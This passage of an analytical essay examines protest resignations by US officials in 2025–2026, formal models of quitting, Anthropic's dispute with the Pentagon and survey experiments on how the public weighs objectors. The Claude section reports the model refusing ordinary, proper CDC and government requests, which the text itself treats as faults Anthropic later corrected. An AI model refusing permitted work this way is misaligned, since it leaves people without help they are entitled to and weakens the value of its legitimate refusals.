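One group, in Washington, led the criminal section of the Civil Rights Division, which would normally investigate a fatal shooting by a law enforcement officer. They left after the head of the division, Harmeet Dhillon, decided not to investigate this one. The other group were prosecutors in the US attorney's office in Minnesota. The most senior was Joseph Thompson, the office's second in command, who quit on 13 January.

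People familiar with Thompson's decision told The New York Times that he objected to pressure from senior department officials for a criminal investigation of Good's widow, and to the department's refusal to let state officials help investigate whether the shooting was lawful. Thompson and three of the colleagues who left with him declined to discuss their reasons. Nobody published a letter like Sassoon's, so readers learned of the objections from unnamed sources, and sceptics had no text to check or author to question.

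These departures probably disrupted the department's work more than those over Adams. Thompson had been running a sprawling fraud investigation that began in 2022, and his deputy on it, Harry Jacobs, left with him. So did the chief of the violent crimes unit. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that by 3 February another eight lawyers had left the office or said they were going. The department was asking the office, now with fewer people, to defend immigration enforcement that was becoming unpopular.

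Even so, in February the Star Tribune still cited the department's refusal to open a civil rights investigation as one cause of the departures. The government needs a judge's permission to drop an indictment but not to decide against an investigation, so no judge was in a position to review the refusal, as Ho had been with the indictment.

### Resigning over a policy

Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned on 17 March 2026 over the American and Israeli war against Iran and posted his resignation letter on social media. According to Griffing's *Trump Official's Scorched Earth Resignation Sends Shockwaves*, he was the first major official in the administration to resign over the war. On paper, he was a highly credible objector. He had served 11 combat tours, joined the CIA and run for Congress as a Republican, and a suicide bomber in Syria had killed his wife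 in 2019.

Kent claimed that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation", which he was unusually well placed to judge as head of the counterterrorism centre. He also claimed that the United States had started the war because of pressure from Israel and "its powerful American lobby". This second claim was easy for his critics to attack. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, wrote "Good riddance" and said he did not want antisemitism in the government. The CNN presenter Jake Tapper remarked that Kent had all but absolved the president of the decision to go to war.

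Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump, called Kent a "crazed egomaniac" who "just wanted to make a splash before getting canned". If Kent was about to lose his job, his resignation is poor evidence about the war, but Budowich offered no proof that he was. Neither Budowich nor Bacon addressed whether an attack had been imminent.

John Murdock, who describes himself as a conservative Christian, had been a lawyer at the Department of the Interior for 18 years, including all of Trump's first term, when he resigned. The New Republic's *Federal Lawyer Quits, Warns Trump Admin Is Creating “a Shitty Country”* quotes his resignation letter, in which he wrote that he was giving up "the stable salary and benefits of a government job" and that his retirement would probably become "less lucrative and more complicated". In return he would keep his integrity, and he called the arithmetic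 "easy".

Murdock sent the letter to his supervisor earlier in 2026, and it became public in October, according to SEJ's *Veteran Interior Dept. Lawyer Resigns In Protest, Claims Lawlessness* (2026). An outsider could check at least one of the letter's accusations. Murdock wrote that the administration had bypassed regulations under the Endangered Species Act for a large sale of oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and that the responsible bureau's acting head then told the public it was upholding the highest environmental standards.

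Murdock also complained of masked federal agents, the abandonment of Afghan allies, payouts for rioters, probable war crimes and a president who "sees himself as Jesus". The New Republic took its headline from his remark about a "shitty country" rather than the lease sale. The Interior Department answered that "one former employee's personal disagreement" did not turn lawful policy into an assault on the rule of law. The length of Murdock's list made that answer easier to give. A lawyer appalled by so many things might well have left even if the lease sale had been perfectly legal. An observer can therefore infer less about the sale from his resignation than Ho could infer about the Adams case from Sassoon's.

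| Resignation | What those who left gave up | Reasons on record | Response | What became of the order or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams case, February 2025 | Senior posts; in Crosswell's case, health insurance too | Detailed letters about one order | Ho quoted the letters; Democrats wrote letters and held an unofficial hearing | The department dropped the case but lost the power to revive it |
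| Minnesota, January 2026 | Senior career posts | Thompson's, from unnamed people | Eight more lawyers left or said they would | The department was still refusing a civil rights investigation in early February |
| Kent, March 2026 | A director's post | A public letter about the war | Republicans attacked his motives and his views on Israel | The war was already under way |
| Murdock, October 2026 | Salary, benefits and some retirement income | A letter about leases and much else | The department dismissed it as one man's opinion | The department stood by its policies |

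### Why so little changed

People may have stopped noticing public resignations. Clark's count for Trump's first term includes 55 full-time officials and 87 people in part-time positions, most of them on advisory boards and committees. Obama or his appointees had chosen 59 of the 87. People who leave an advisory board give up very little, and Clark thinks that most of the first-term resigners wanted to distance themselves from Trump more than to stop anything. When six members left the presidential advisory council on HIV and AIDS in June 2017, Trump waited six months and dismissed the rest.

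The Revolving Door Project's list for the second term is also long, and it also includes departures that may not have been protests. It names four leaders of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who left in August 2025, nearly the whole board of the Fulbright scholarships, and an acting tax commissioner who left over a deal to share immigrants' tax data. But it also names the chair of an accounting regulator, who praised her staff in her announcement and objected to nothing. The Treasury's top lawyer is on the list because he resigned within hours of the announcement of a $1.8 billion fund that could pay Trump's allies. According to people who knew of his letter, he wrote that he was grateful to have worked for Trump.

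The frequency of protest resignations cannot explain why Sassoon's did not stop the department. She resigned less than four weeks into the term, when such resignations were still a novelty, and her letter was national news the same day. Frequency may reduce the attention later resigners get, as it perhaps did for Murdock, but it shouldn't change what a careful observer learns from any one case. A Fulbright board member's resignation over something else does not make it more likely that Sassoon would have resigned over a proper order.

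Partisan discounting is a more plausible explanation for why resignations fail, since people readily assume that officials who attack a president belong to the other party. Sassoon seems to have anticipated this. Her letter mentioned that she had clerked for Antonin Scalia, the conservative Supreme Court justice (quoted in Mediaite's *Top NY Prosecutor Quits In Scathing Letter Accusing Pam Bondi*). She also belonged to the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group. Scotten said that he did not share the usual criticisms of the administration, and Kent and Murdock were also on the right. If party labels were what stopped resignations from working, these four should have had more effect than most.

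Each of these officials was attacked on different grounds. Bove accused Sassoon of disobedience, Budowich called Kent vain, and the Interior Department treated what Murdock said as personal opinion. Conservative credentials therefore rule out one line of attack, but a spokesman can still use others.

Control of Congress explains more. In 1973 the opposition chaired the committees, and within weeks it had subpoenas and a budget for an inquiry. In 2025 Republicans led both chambers, so the Democrats who took up the Adams resignations had none of those powers, though their complaint was the same. Only a court acted, because it needed no majority in Congress, and it acted only on the one decision that required its consent.

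Republican control of Congress can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans also controlled both chambers in March 2004, when Bush gave way to Comey and Mueller. Bush was up for re-election that year, while Trump could not run again and so had less to fear from a bad week of news. Bove's motion also remained useful after the prosecutors left, because a motion to dismiss works no matter who signs it, as long as the judge has no way to refuse it. The letter to Georgia, by contrast, would have lost its use in 2021 if officials had resigned over it.

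Public resignations also can't show how often threats to resign work, because they leave out the threats that succeeded, like those of 2004 and 2021. Sassoon's resignation became public because her threat failed. Nobody knows how many threats have succeeded since January 2025.

### The case for staying

If resigning rarely changes the policy, it may do harm by changing who is left. After the Minnesota resignations, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued in *Should You Resign?*, on Marginal Revolution, that "every principled resignation is an adverse selection". Adverse selection happens in a market when the wrong people stay, as when healthy people drop an insurance policy and sick people keep it. An office gets worse in the same way if its scrupulous members leave and the others stay.

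*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a formal model in which the people who resign are mostly moderates.

The model has two periods with a presidential election between them. A policy is a point on a line, and the existing policy sits at 0. An official who would like policy to be at *b* values a policy *x* at

|*b*| − |*b* − *x*|

so any move towards *b* is a gain and any move away from it is a loss. Officials who care about policy are "zealots" in the model, however mild their views, and those who care only about their pay are "slackers". When the president imposes a policy that a zealot dislikes, the zealot can help to carry it out or quit. Quitting doesn't stop the policy. It spares the official the unpleasantness of taking part, but it also gives up any chance to shape policy under the next president. The official therefore quits if the loss from taking part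 is greater than the value of waiting.

If a hostile president moves policy from 0 to −0.2, every official who wants it above 0 loses the same 0.2, because policy is now that much further from what they want. But officials who want large changes have more reason to wait, because they would gain more from a friendly successor than those who were nearly content with policy at 0. The table applies the model's equations to three invented officials, assuming an even chance that the next president will want policy at 0.75.

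| Policy the official wants | Value of waiting | Loss from taking part | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.20 | Quits |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Quits |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Stays |

If the friendly side's chance of winning rises to 60 per cent, the middle official stays as well, but the mildest still leaves. After a few changes of party, mostly extremists and slackers remain in the agency. This hardly hurts the president who drove the others out, since the slackers will do as he asks. It mainly hurts a later president from the other party, because the people who would have worked hardest on that president's plans have left.

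Cameron and de Figueiredo assume that protest resignations have no effect, so their model cannot show this. In the model, the policy goes ahead whoever quits, nobody outside learns anything from the departure, and Congress does not constrain the president. These assumptions are fair for many of the resignations of 2025 and 2026. The prediction about moderates is also doubtful. In the model, the most extreme opponents stay, but studies cited in the paper found that departures rise when the presidency changes party, especially among officials whose views are furthest from the new president's.

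The objection that officials can do more good by staying applies to some resignations more than others. Sassoon had to obey or leave, because Bove had given her a direct order, and he suspended two of her prosecutors as soon as she refused it. Murdock did not face such an immediate choice. An Interior Department lawyer who stays and keeps pointing out legal flaws may cause a good deal of useful delay, and his replacement may not look for those flaws.

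Tabarrok advises officials to stay, at least for now. They can insist on written orders, go to an inspector general or a professional-conduct office, and build alliances that outlast political appointees. He grants that a resignation shows how much an issue matters and makes everyone aware that everyone else has noticed. Richardson's resignation did both in 1973, when resigning was like lighting a beacon. "But today, who is there to be called?" he asks. When an order needs a judge's approval, part of the answer is a judge such as Ho.

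In Persuasion's *Don't Quit, You Wavering Bureaucrat*, Sam Kahn argues that officials should refuse illegal orders and stay in their jobs until someone dismisses them, on the theory that it is hard to dismiss everybody. He quotes Russell Vought, the head of Trump's budget office, who said in 2023 that he wanted civil servants to be "traumatically affected" and to dread going to work. Resigning in protest helps an administration that wants its staff to leave. In May 2025 a group of senior officials at the National Endowment for the Arts left together over cuts to its grants, and a theatre director who campaigns for arts funding warned that their departures could make it easier to abolish the agency.

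This is good advice for people whose agency the president wants to close. It fits the Minnesota prosecutors less well, because the department needed lawyers there to defend its immigration policy. Collective refusal also has limits. If all two dozen lawyers in Bove's meeting had held out, he would have had to dismiss them or file the motion without a career lawyer's name on it. That might have embarrassed him in court, but he could still have filed it.

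Tabarrok himself gives the strongest reply to the case for staying. Most officials are ready to say no to one big betrayal, but a series of small compromises wears them down until they do things they would once have refused. Sullivan's signature is a sadder example of what can happen to people who stay. He reportedly signed to protect his colleagues, and that decent impulse allowed the motion to go ahead.

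After a protest against immigration enforcement in Spokane in 2025, the Justice Department told US attorneys to prioritise prosecuting such protesters. Richard Barker, the US attorney in eastern Washington, authorised an investigation, and his staff began preparing a conspiracy charge against nine people, which could have meant six years in prison. Barker did not think anyone had really been hurt, and he resigned that July. He explained why in a television interview more than eight months later, in March 2026.

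## Claude at the Pentagon: refusals by the model and refusal by the company

Barker explained his resignation himself, though late. The AI model Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, but outsiders seem to have heard about it only the following March, through court papers about a different refusal.

The other refusal came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the US military use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. Unlike Claude, which had turned down individual requests, Anthropic rejected a contract term. It published its reasons and lost the Pentagon as a customer.

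### What Claude refused

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the CDC episode in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, rather than Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national security agencies. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and its own business partners so that the CDC could use the model for its work. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even careless, or that it disliked the solution.

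The CDC issue took some time to fix. Amodei began trading emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in December 2025, and one of those emails describes the issue as "now almost resolved". Lin also cites two declarations that Michael made for the lawsuit in March 2026, which is probably how the episode became public.

PJ Media reports a wider set of refusals, saying the appeal record describes Claude declining government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. In Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's lawyers concede that commercial versions of Claude "may refuse" to work with classified material. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals judges found that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude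 from doing tasks government users requested. PJ Media is the only source here for the threat assessments and intercepts. Its details need checking against other sources because the article reproduces a passage that wrongly names the dissenting judge as the author of the majority opinion.

These refusals were unlike Richardson's and Sassoon's. An intelligence analyst who wants help with an intercepted message about violence is doing ordinary work, and none of the accounts suggests that the requests were improper. Anthropic treated the refusals as faults to fix and trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than the commercial model does.

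When a model refuses proper requests, all its refusals become weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one government request in a hundred is wrongful, and that a model refuses 90 per cent of wrongful requests and 3 per cent of proper ones. Its refusals have a likelihood ratio of 30, twice that of the imaginary official's resignation. But out of a thousand requests, the model will refuse nine wrongful ones and about 30 proper ones, so the chance that a refused request was wrongful is only 23 per cent. The official's single resignation was more persuasive because it concerned an order that people already suspected, while most of what a model handles is routine.

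The CDC refusals also had only a brief operational effect, because the company that supplied the model adjusted the service. Nixon needed a person willing to sign the letter to Cox, and Bove spent four days finding a career lawyer to sign his motion. At the CDC, nobody had to resign or defend the request in public.

### What Anthropic asks Claude to do

Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some orders that a conscientious official would refuse. *Claude's Constitution* explains which ones. It describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic also uses it in training. People who seize power illegitimately have usually needed soldiers, officials and ordinary employees to cooperate, and have failed when too many refused. If AI systems can do that work instead, this check may disappear. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that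 such a seizure requires, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. The letter Jeffrey Clark drafted for Georgia in December 2020 would fail all three tests, while a request to summarise an intercepted message normally would not.

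The constitution also limits how Claude may object. Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation", which means that it tells the user it is not helping, though not necessarily why, instead of quietly doing the task badly. It can raise concerns, suggest alternatives or ask for further authorisation, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist being retrained. Anthropic also does not want it to use refusals as leverage over events. Richardson made a similar distinction in 1973, when he refused to fire Cox but told Bork to go ahead if his conscience allowed it.

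An objection made within the conversation reaches only the person who gave the instruction. Claude may report misconduct through a channel that someone with the proper authority has given it. Anthropic accepts in principle that Claude could report severe wrongdoing to outsiders without permission after other options have failed. For now, it wants Claude to almost entirely rule this out, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no established way to receive such reports.

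That caution is reasonable, because a model with the error rates in the example above would send investigators about three false reports for every true one. But the caution also means that the only person who knows about a refusal is often the one best placed to hide it. Sassoon's letter reached Judge Ho because she wrote it to be read and former judges then put it in front of him.

It isn't clear how far any of this applies to the Pentagon. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov may be one of them. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, after the trouble at the CDC, and warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. The text alone is not enough to conclude that a model on a classified network would refuse an order like the one Trump wanted Rosen to carry out.

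### The company's refusal

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for some time before it objected to them. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

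In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two.

Amodei gave Michael different reasons for objecting to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. His objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, since the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would still apply if Claude worked perfectly.

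Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until five o'clock on Friday the 27th. If it still refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to take Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

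Amodei published his answer on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said he "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Ruckelshaus had also refused for reasons of conscience, and Richardson had also acknowledged the president's authority in his letter while declining to act on it. Unlike Richardson, Amodei explained what he thought was wrong with the demand.

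The contract was almost the only means Anthropic had of controlling how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or switch it off once the military has deployed it. It could influence the model only before deployment, through training, and this became important in court.

### The punishment and the replacement

At 3:47 on Friday afternoon, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and others were cancelling contracts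 or blocking access.

Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. Hegseth relied on two of them. According to Anthropic's brief, the government had never publicly used one of the two, and had used the wider act containing it only once, against a Swiss company with Russian backing.

Other officials acted as though Anthropic posed no such danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that can help defend computer networks, and briefed several agencies on it. The NSA began using it that month, according to news reports cited by Lin.

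The Pentagon replaced Anthropic about as quickly as Haig had replaced Ruckelshaus. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater" and called much of the messaging about it lies. Other companies were also willing to sell. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, unlike Anthropic, other model-makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

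Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it on 13 March, in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers stood to win business from Anthropic's exclusion, so the brief is hard to attribute to self-interest. Retired senior officers, former secretaries of the armed services, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also filed in support of Anthropic. Nobody had filed in support of the government when Anthropic submitted its main brief in April. However, these filings reflect the views of organised groups and are little evidence of what the wider public thinks.

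Hegseth sent congressional committees the legally required notice of the designation. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, but a reporting requirement would not decide whether a supplier can prohibit a lawful use. In 1973, senators could accuse Nixon of breaking a promise they had extracted from Richardson. No comparable promise to Congress protected Anthropic's two restrictions, which existed only in a contract that the Pentagon wanted to change.

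### Why elected officials might be right to insist

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. When the government won an early ruling, acting attorney general Todd Blanche made the argument more calmly, writing that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*).

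Nixon made this argument to Bork, and Bove made it to Sassoon, but it is stronger against Amodei. Richardson had made a public commitment to the Senate that confirmed him, and Sassoon was a federal prosecutor with duties to a court. Amodei runs a private company, and voters who dislike his judgement about war cannot remove him. Another company's chief executive might use the same power to protect a foreign market or a political friend.

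Michael also declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon phone the company in real time when it wanted an exception to a restriction. A commander under attack could hardly do that. He also said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when speaking to another software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, but an officer who heard about the remark could fairly wonder what would happen next time. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave this operational uncertainty too little weight.

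NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. By the Pentagon's account, the dispute was about who decides how Claude may be used.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier. Anthropic never disputed its right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The same reasons do much less to justify telling a company that makes fighter jet parts to stop using Claude for payroll.

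Limiting a model to "lawful" uses also restrains the government less than it appears to. In 2004 Gonzales told Comey that the president had already decided whether the NSA's surveillance was legal. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses on a classified network, where it cannot see what happens, agrees to whatever the administration's own lawyers approve. Elected officials may still be the right people to make that decision, but then the check has to come from someone inside the government, like Comey or Goldsmith.

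### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. It won in San Francisco on 27 August and lost in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit on 25 September.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one designation | A second designation, covering Pentagon work |
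| Who can be a supply-chain risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No | The Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking so |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | Anthropic lost the work because it refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | The government gave no hearing beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to respond were enough |

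Lin was struck by how little evidence the government had. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation or use hidden access. By August the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's conduct in the press. Lin had already temporarily blocked the measures in her March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

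Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he held that a company "manipulates" a product under the statute when it trains restrictions into it, even if it intends no harm. Claude's refusals then became evidence against Anthropic, because they showed that the company was, as MeriTalk quotes him, "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

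The model's refusals had not restrained any official when they happened, but they later helped the government defend its exclusion of Anthropic. They are weak support for that exclusion. At the CDC, Anthropic was not enforcing either of its two restrictions, and it helped get the agency working again. If the refusals there are evidence of its intentions at all, they suggest that it gives way when an agency has a legitimate need. Lin also found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before the military uses it, and that deployed models do not change by themselves.

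Katsas still had a point about capability. Anthropic admits in its own brief that Claude, like all AI models, can behave unpredictably, and no set of tests covers every situation that might arise in a war. A president can ask officials beforehand whether they will refuse, as Trump asked Donoghue and Engel, but a general has no equally good way to find out how a model will respond to an instruction nobody has tried on it.

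Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Anthropic's lawyers had made a related point, correct as far as it goes, that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms without complaint and subverted its systems in secret.

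The rulings can both stand because they rest on different statutes. Lin's judgment leaves Anthropic free to work with civilian agencies and ended the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. The D.C. Circuit's judgment lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for the Pentagon. On free speech, however, the judges disagreed about why the government acted.

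On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its active judges. It argued that the panel had extended a law against hostile foreigners so that it could reach every government contractor. It also argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since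 2018.

### Was the refusal a credible sacrifice?

Anthropic lost the agreement worth up to $200 million, and it told the D.C. Circuit that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation, calling the harm "relatively contained" and the company's interests "primarily financial". A person who resigns in protest can lose more than money. Hall Hall lost the career she had spent 33 years building, whereas Amodei stayed in his job, and investors and employees shared the cost of his decision.

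The Pentagon explained Anthropic's refusal as a bid for attention. Michael's memo accused the company of using the negotiations for "public relations", and Hegseth called its position "corporate virtue-signaling". In the terms used earlier for officials, they were claiming that *g*, the profit from a noisy exit, was larger than the cost *c*. The claim is plausible, because Anthropic presents itself as the AI company that takes safety seriously, and a public fight with the government over a promise is excellent advertising for that. It could attract customers who worry about surveillance and engineers who are deciding where to work. Anthropic's constitution describes commercial success as central to its mission, so the company had good reason to consider these benefits.

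But we should compare the gains and losses that Amodei could foresee on 26 February. Hegseth had told him two days earlier what the losses would be, and they went far beyond one contract. A ban on all dealings with military contractors, if carried out literally, would have cut Anthropic off from Google and Amazon, which both sell services to the military and each own at least a tenth of the company. A firm that only wanted good publicity could have signed, announced some safeguards and kept the money, which is roughly what Amodei accused OpenAI of doing. I think the refusal was good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said. Lin's injunction and the government's interest in Mythos later reduced the damage, but Amodei could not have counted on either.

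Anthropic's refusal was much weaker evidence about the Pentagon. Sassoon's resignation gave Judge Ho evidence about a particular order from someone who had received it and attended the meeting that led to it. Nobody had ordered Anthropic to help spy on Americans. Amodei was refusing to permit something that might happen later, on a network where his company could not have seen it.

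## Experiments on how people respond to an objector, human or machine

Newspaper readers may not weigh an official's resignation or Anthropic's refusal as a careful observer would. Researchers can measure how people respond to an objection with survey experiments, in which they randomly give people different versions of the same story and compare their answers. Any difference between the groups comes from the version or from chance.

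### Generals who contradict the president

The experiments closest to a protest resignation involve generals. *Danger Close* (Robinson 2018), a Stanford doctoral dissertation, tested what happens when the military disagrees with a president. In December 2016, 1,000 Americans each read two short news stories about a president who wanted to intervene abroad. In one, Russia was threatening a small former Soviet state, and in the other, an authoritarian government was fighting protesters. The president was a Democrat in some versions and a Republican in others, and either was believable because Donald Trump was about to succeed Barack Obama.

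In Robinson's experiment, people read that the military had said nothing about a planned intervention, supported it or opposed it. Where the military opposed the plan, an active-duty commander spoke to the press, someone leaked an internal memo, or a retired commander criticised the plan on cable news. None of them gave reasons. Robinson found that both active and retired officers could influence opinion, even after he accounted for the president's party and the reader's. Their influence depended considerably on whether readers saw the military as credible.

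An active-duty general who openly contradicts the president risks a career, while a leaker or a retired general usually risks less. If readers weighed that risk, the active-duty general should have persuaded them most. Robinson expected all three to work about equally well, because readers would respond to the objector's military status, and the influence of retired officers fits his expectation. But only about 100 people read each version of each story. Even if we combine the versions with Democratic and Republican presidents, a gap of less than ten points between two kinds of objection could easily be due to chance.

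Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, used a much larger sample of nearly 12,000 interviews. Americans who read that senior military leaders opposed an intervention became more opposed to it. Endorsements increased support, but by less. One possible explanation is Robinson's argument that contradicting a president is more informative because it can harm the speaker's career. Another is that people may pay more attention to warnings than to approval. The military's views seemed to influence people mainly by changing how legitimate they thought the mission was, and less by changing whether they expected it to succeed.

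Generals start with more public trust than most objectors. In a September 2017 poll cited by Robinson, 72 per cent of Americans trusted military leaders to handle North Korea responsibly, and 37 per cent trusted Trump. People also care about soldiers' views for a reason that has little to do with expertise. In France, Israel, Britain and the United States, people are more willing to support an operation if they think the soldiers favour it, partly because they don't want to send unwilling people into danger. That concern doesn't apply when a language model declines to write a memo.

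### Whether people notice the cost

No officer resigned in any of these experiments. The closest test of whether professional risk matters is a comparison, described by the political science website Good Authority, of active-duty and retired generals who endorse presidential candidates. An active-duty general takes a much greater professional risk by endorsing anyone, but the results were roughly the same for both groups. Partisans did not change their vote. Among independents, about 12 per cent of the sample, support for the Democrat was nearly ten points higher when the generals favoured him, in both 2012 and 2020. The researchers thought this was because a military endorsement of a Democrat seemed surprising.

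People may not have known that the two kinds of general were taking different risks. A resignation makes the loss much easier to notice, because anyone who reads news of it learns that the official has left.

Joseph (2018), in *National Security Whistleblowing*, registered an experiment to test more directly whether laws that punish whistleblowers harshly affect what the public believes. It starts from the argument that outsiders cannot check most claims about secret wrongdoing, so the government cannot reward only the true ones. By this argument, punishing every whistleblower harshly would discourage the dishonest ones and make the rest more believable. The registration reports no results.

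There is some evidence that people consider an accuser's motives. Weitz-Shapiro and Winters (2015) ran a survey experiment on political corruption in Brazil, where they expected voters to find it hard to judge sources. All but the very least educated respondents distinguished between more and less credible accusers. Signalling theory requires this kind of judgement, but the experiment varied who made the accusation, not what the accuser had given up.

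Asking people whether an official should resign is less useful. In September 2018 an anonymous member of Trump's administration wrote in The New York Times that officials were secretly working to frustrate parts of his agenda. In a poll reported by The Washington Times (2018), 53 per cent said the writer should have signed the article and resigned, a view held by 77 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats. Many Democrats presumably wanted the writer to stay and keep obstructing Trump, so we learn little from their answers about whom they would believe.

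### Partisan readers

Party also affects whether people find an objector credible. In another experiment, Robinson found that Americans do not generally mind retired officers taking political sides. They find an officer less credible only when the officer sides with the other party. This supports Sassoon's decision to mention her conservative credentials.

How much a messenger's party matters depends on the subject. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, compared messages about a range of international issues. On some, even a generic expert or one from the opposing party could change people's minds, while on others only messages from a political party had any effect. *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure*, a small online experiment on news stories, found that conservatives trusted whistleblowers more than official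 sources and liberals did the opposite. These findings are preliminary, and the pattern might reverse when a different party holds power.

Partisans sometimes respond to bad news about their own side. In the experiment reported in *Collision with Collusion*, some Americans were randomly chosen to see additional headlines about Trump's alleged ties to Russia. Republicans who saw them rated his performance lower, and the effect was larger than among Democrats. Independents who saw them rated him somewhat higher, which is hard to explain. Clicking through to the articles didn't change the effects.

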